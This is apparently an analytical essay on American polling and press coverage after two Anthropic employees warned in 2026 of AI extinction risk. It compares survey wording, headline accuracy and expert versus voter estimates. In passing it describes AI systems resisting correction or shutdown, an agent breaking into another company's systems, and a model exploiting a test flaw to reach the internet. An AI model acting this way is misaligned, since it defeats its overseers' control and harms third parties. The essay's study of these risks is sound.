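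Polls soon followed Coxon's post. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances.

From September 24 to 28, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the AP and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them said AI was developing too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying so. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

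On September 30, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so by themselves.

The difference between the 27 percent in June and Quinnipiac's 73 percent could come entirely from the wording of the questions, so it doesn't show that fear of extinction almost tripled. The June question was whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen. A person who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction could sensibly answer "not likely" to the first question and "very concerned" to the second.

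The two late-September polls show how large such differences can be. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The total, 77 percent, is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC that development was too fast. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in a few days. The warnings would have needed a very large effect for anyone to distinguish it from differences like this between questions.

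Polls can show a change in opinion only when they repeat a question in the same words, and the clearest example shows hardly any change. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53 percent did. If the second sample was about as large as the first, chance could easily explain the drop. But the question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction.

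Public opinion of AI had also been getting worse well before Coxon resigned. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that the March figure was 11 points higher than a year earlier. Semafor reports that in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before.

Even a clear jump in September wouldn't show that Coxon had caused it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centers. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the post, but after 159 million views many people in the control group would already know about it.

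### What oversight people want

Large majorities support rules for AI in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent thought it was important for the US to establish guardrails, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback, though not one that people would feel themselves, such as waiting longer for a medicine.

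About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Slightly under half gave the same priority to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Americans still cared about jobs after more than two weeks of news about extinction. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding, although a single poll can't show whether concern about jobs would have been higher without that news.

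People can support slower development for reasons other than fear of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Most of this support existed before the warnings. In February and March, 65 percent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

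Polls by advocacy groups find similar majorities, but these groups want a particular answer and choose the questions. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". That wording strongly encourages agreement, since few people would expect a technology without proper safeguards to be safe. The AI Policy Institute's poll in the previous section should be read with the same caution. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC have no campaign to promote, so their figures are better evidence of how many people want safety rules.

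### How well the coverage described the warning

Hubinger's warning can serve as a test of accuracy because he was fairly precise. He put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade. In a further post, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI starts improving AI.

Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, included the probability. Two other headlines left it out and mixed up the dates. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) put "within a decade" inside the quotation marks, but Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which is less than half as long. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) also gave Coxon Hubinger's time frame, and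 it called Coxon a safety researcher, although his job was training models.

The articles themselves were better than their headlines:

| Article | Probability | Time frame | Risk from present models | How AI would kill people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business | Over 10% | Next decade | Low | Not explained |
| Williamson | Over 10% | Ten years | Not mentioned | Not explained |
| Leong | Over 10% | Coming decade | Not mentioned | Not explained |
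| Huamani (AP) | None | End of the decade | Not mentioned | Not explained |

Huamani's story left out Hubinger and reported only the warning from Coxon, who had given no probability. The story's version of that warning was also milder than what he wrote. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone, but the AP reported that "some" of them believed it could "threaten human life". The AP's wording may be a more accurate description of what AI developers think.

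Confusing the two time frames matters more than it may seem. If a risk *P* is spread evenly over *T* years, the risk in each year is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Someone who combined Hubinger's 10 percent with Coxon's deadline, a little over four years away, would get about 2.4 percent a year. Neither man thinks the risk is spread evenly, since it depends on systems nobody has built yet, but combining the two figures would still more than double the apparent annual risk. The two headlines made the opposite mistake and made Coxon's warning less alarming by giving it a later date than he had.

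The most serious omission is probably the caveat about present models. Both Fox Business and the progressive news site Common Dreams included it. A reader who never saw it could conclude that the chatbot on their phone has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, which would greatly overstate the danger of a system that Hubinger considers low-risk.

None of the four articles explained how AI would kill people, but neither had Hubinger. Swoboda and colleagues describe the usual argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, continuing to run and acquiring more resources will help it reach it. If such a system also became far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. Even without such a system, criminals or terrorists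 could use AI to design biological weapons.

Someone who has read only that AI could kill everyone, without these steps, can't ask which step is doubtful and has to accept or reject the whole claim on trust. Even the Axios columnists who urged readers to take the warnings seriously called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

People also interpret probabilities differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Boeing's estimate would rest on flight data and there is no data on superintelligence. But that is hardly a reason to feel safer,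 so the public's alarm isn't just a misunderstanding.

The same article lists estimates by other well-known figures, not all of which are specifically about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes in which people survive.

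### Voters' and experts' estimates of the risks

If coverage exaggerates the danger, the public should rate it higher than experts do. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and severity of 18 risks, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than experts did. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.31 for likelihood and 0.65 for severity.

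The two groups largely agreed on how the risks compare. Both thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more severe if they happened. Voters still rated existential risks as more likely than experts did. Voters were also relatively more worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear human users than autonomous agents. They preferred slower development than experts did.

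Voters may still be right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether voters are too alarmed or experts are too complacent. If experts are too complacent, it may be because they have an incentive to play down risks they may be helping to cause. The experts may also be unrepresentative. The researchers wrote to 8,000 people who had published papers at leading conferences, and only 1.5 percent took part.

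Experts' probabilities are unreliable too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified losing control of advanced AI as the cause, the figure rose to 10 percent, even though extinction from that one cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Nolan calls the 10 percent close to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger's covers one decade and the survey question had no deadline. Voters' and experts' fears are easier to compare when both groups answer the same questions, as they did for Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

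### Does human-sounding language distort the risk?

Reports of AI risk often describe models in human terms, as when they "go rogue", "escape" or "want" to avoid shutdown. Freire and colleagues argue that ordinary grammar can encourage readers to see a mind in a program. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as an intentional speaker. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, but whose goals and limits come from people.

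In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues tested whether such language affects trust. They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, randomly assigning each person human-like or more neutral wording. The human-like wording described the products as thinking, acting, communicating or having biological traits. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording, and the effect of the wording varied with the product and with participants' age.

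This result casts doubt on the common assumption that human-like descriptions make everyone trust AI more. But the experiment concerned products that people might use, and a word that makes no difference to trust in a product could still make a news story more frightening. "The model escaped" and "the model used a flaw in the test software to reach the internet" could describe the same event. The first may make readers think of a prisoner who resents captivity, and it leaves out the flaw that engineers would have to fix. Researchers could test this by showing each version to different people and asking them what happened and what it implies about the next model.

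Human terms can also mislead people who are inclined to dismiss the risk. The argument about self-preservation doesn't depend on machines having feelings, because a system could act to stay switched on just because it can't finish its task otherwise. But someone who thinks only a conscious machine could resist being turned off, and is sure that chatbots aren't conscious, may see nothing to worry about.

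### Hype, dismissal and preparation

Critics of hype have good reason to ask who benefits from the warnings. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing, of shifting blame, or of seeking rules that suit them. VandeHei and Allen reported in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's post with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

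The accusation that the warnings are marketing fits Coxon poorly. He resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the site that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. The warning would also have been poor marketing to the public, since 74 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though investors may have drawn a different conclusion from it. Even a sincere warning can lead to rules that protect the largest companies, so the critics don't need to show that anyone is lying.

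The evidence that frightening talk has inflated the public's beliefs about AI is weak. The Bentley-Gallup survey of 2026 asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, about as well or worse. For most of the tasks, Gallup found that opinion had moved slightly from "better" toward "about as well", even as more people concluded that AI did more harm than good. The survey predates Coxon's post, and the ratings might have fallen further without the warnings, but critics of hype would have expected them to rise.

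Safety advocates can point to the incidents of that summer, including one in which an AI agent broke into another company's systems. A person who thought an agent could only follow its instructions would have seen no need to guard against that. FrontierMath is another example of how quickly a belief in AI's limits can go out of date. If governments wait until everyone agrees that a danger is real, they may have too little time to write rules or train inspectors. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence makes this more worrying, because developing one would also take time.

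It is less clear that dismissing AI as hype delays preparation. Most Americans wanted more regulation months before the September warnings, and a quarter of voters thought extinction likely without naming AI among their top issues. For those voters, low priority seems a bigger obstacle than disbelief. President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Someone who thought AI was mostly hype would have little reason to fear that. The advocates' argument is stronger for officials who think the danger is imaginary, but polls of the public can't show how many there are.

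In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the systems can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the gap is widening between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

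The gap between GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect mathematics score and the best models' results on freelance work supports Kapoor and colleagues' point about open-ended tasks. Better defenses against cyberattacks or biological weapons would be worth having whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent, so both sides could support them. The disagreement with Hubinger is over timing. If Hubinger is right that AI could soon improve itself faster than people can respond, reforms that take ten years would come too late. Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to slow the effects of AI, which would leave time to correct many mistakes.
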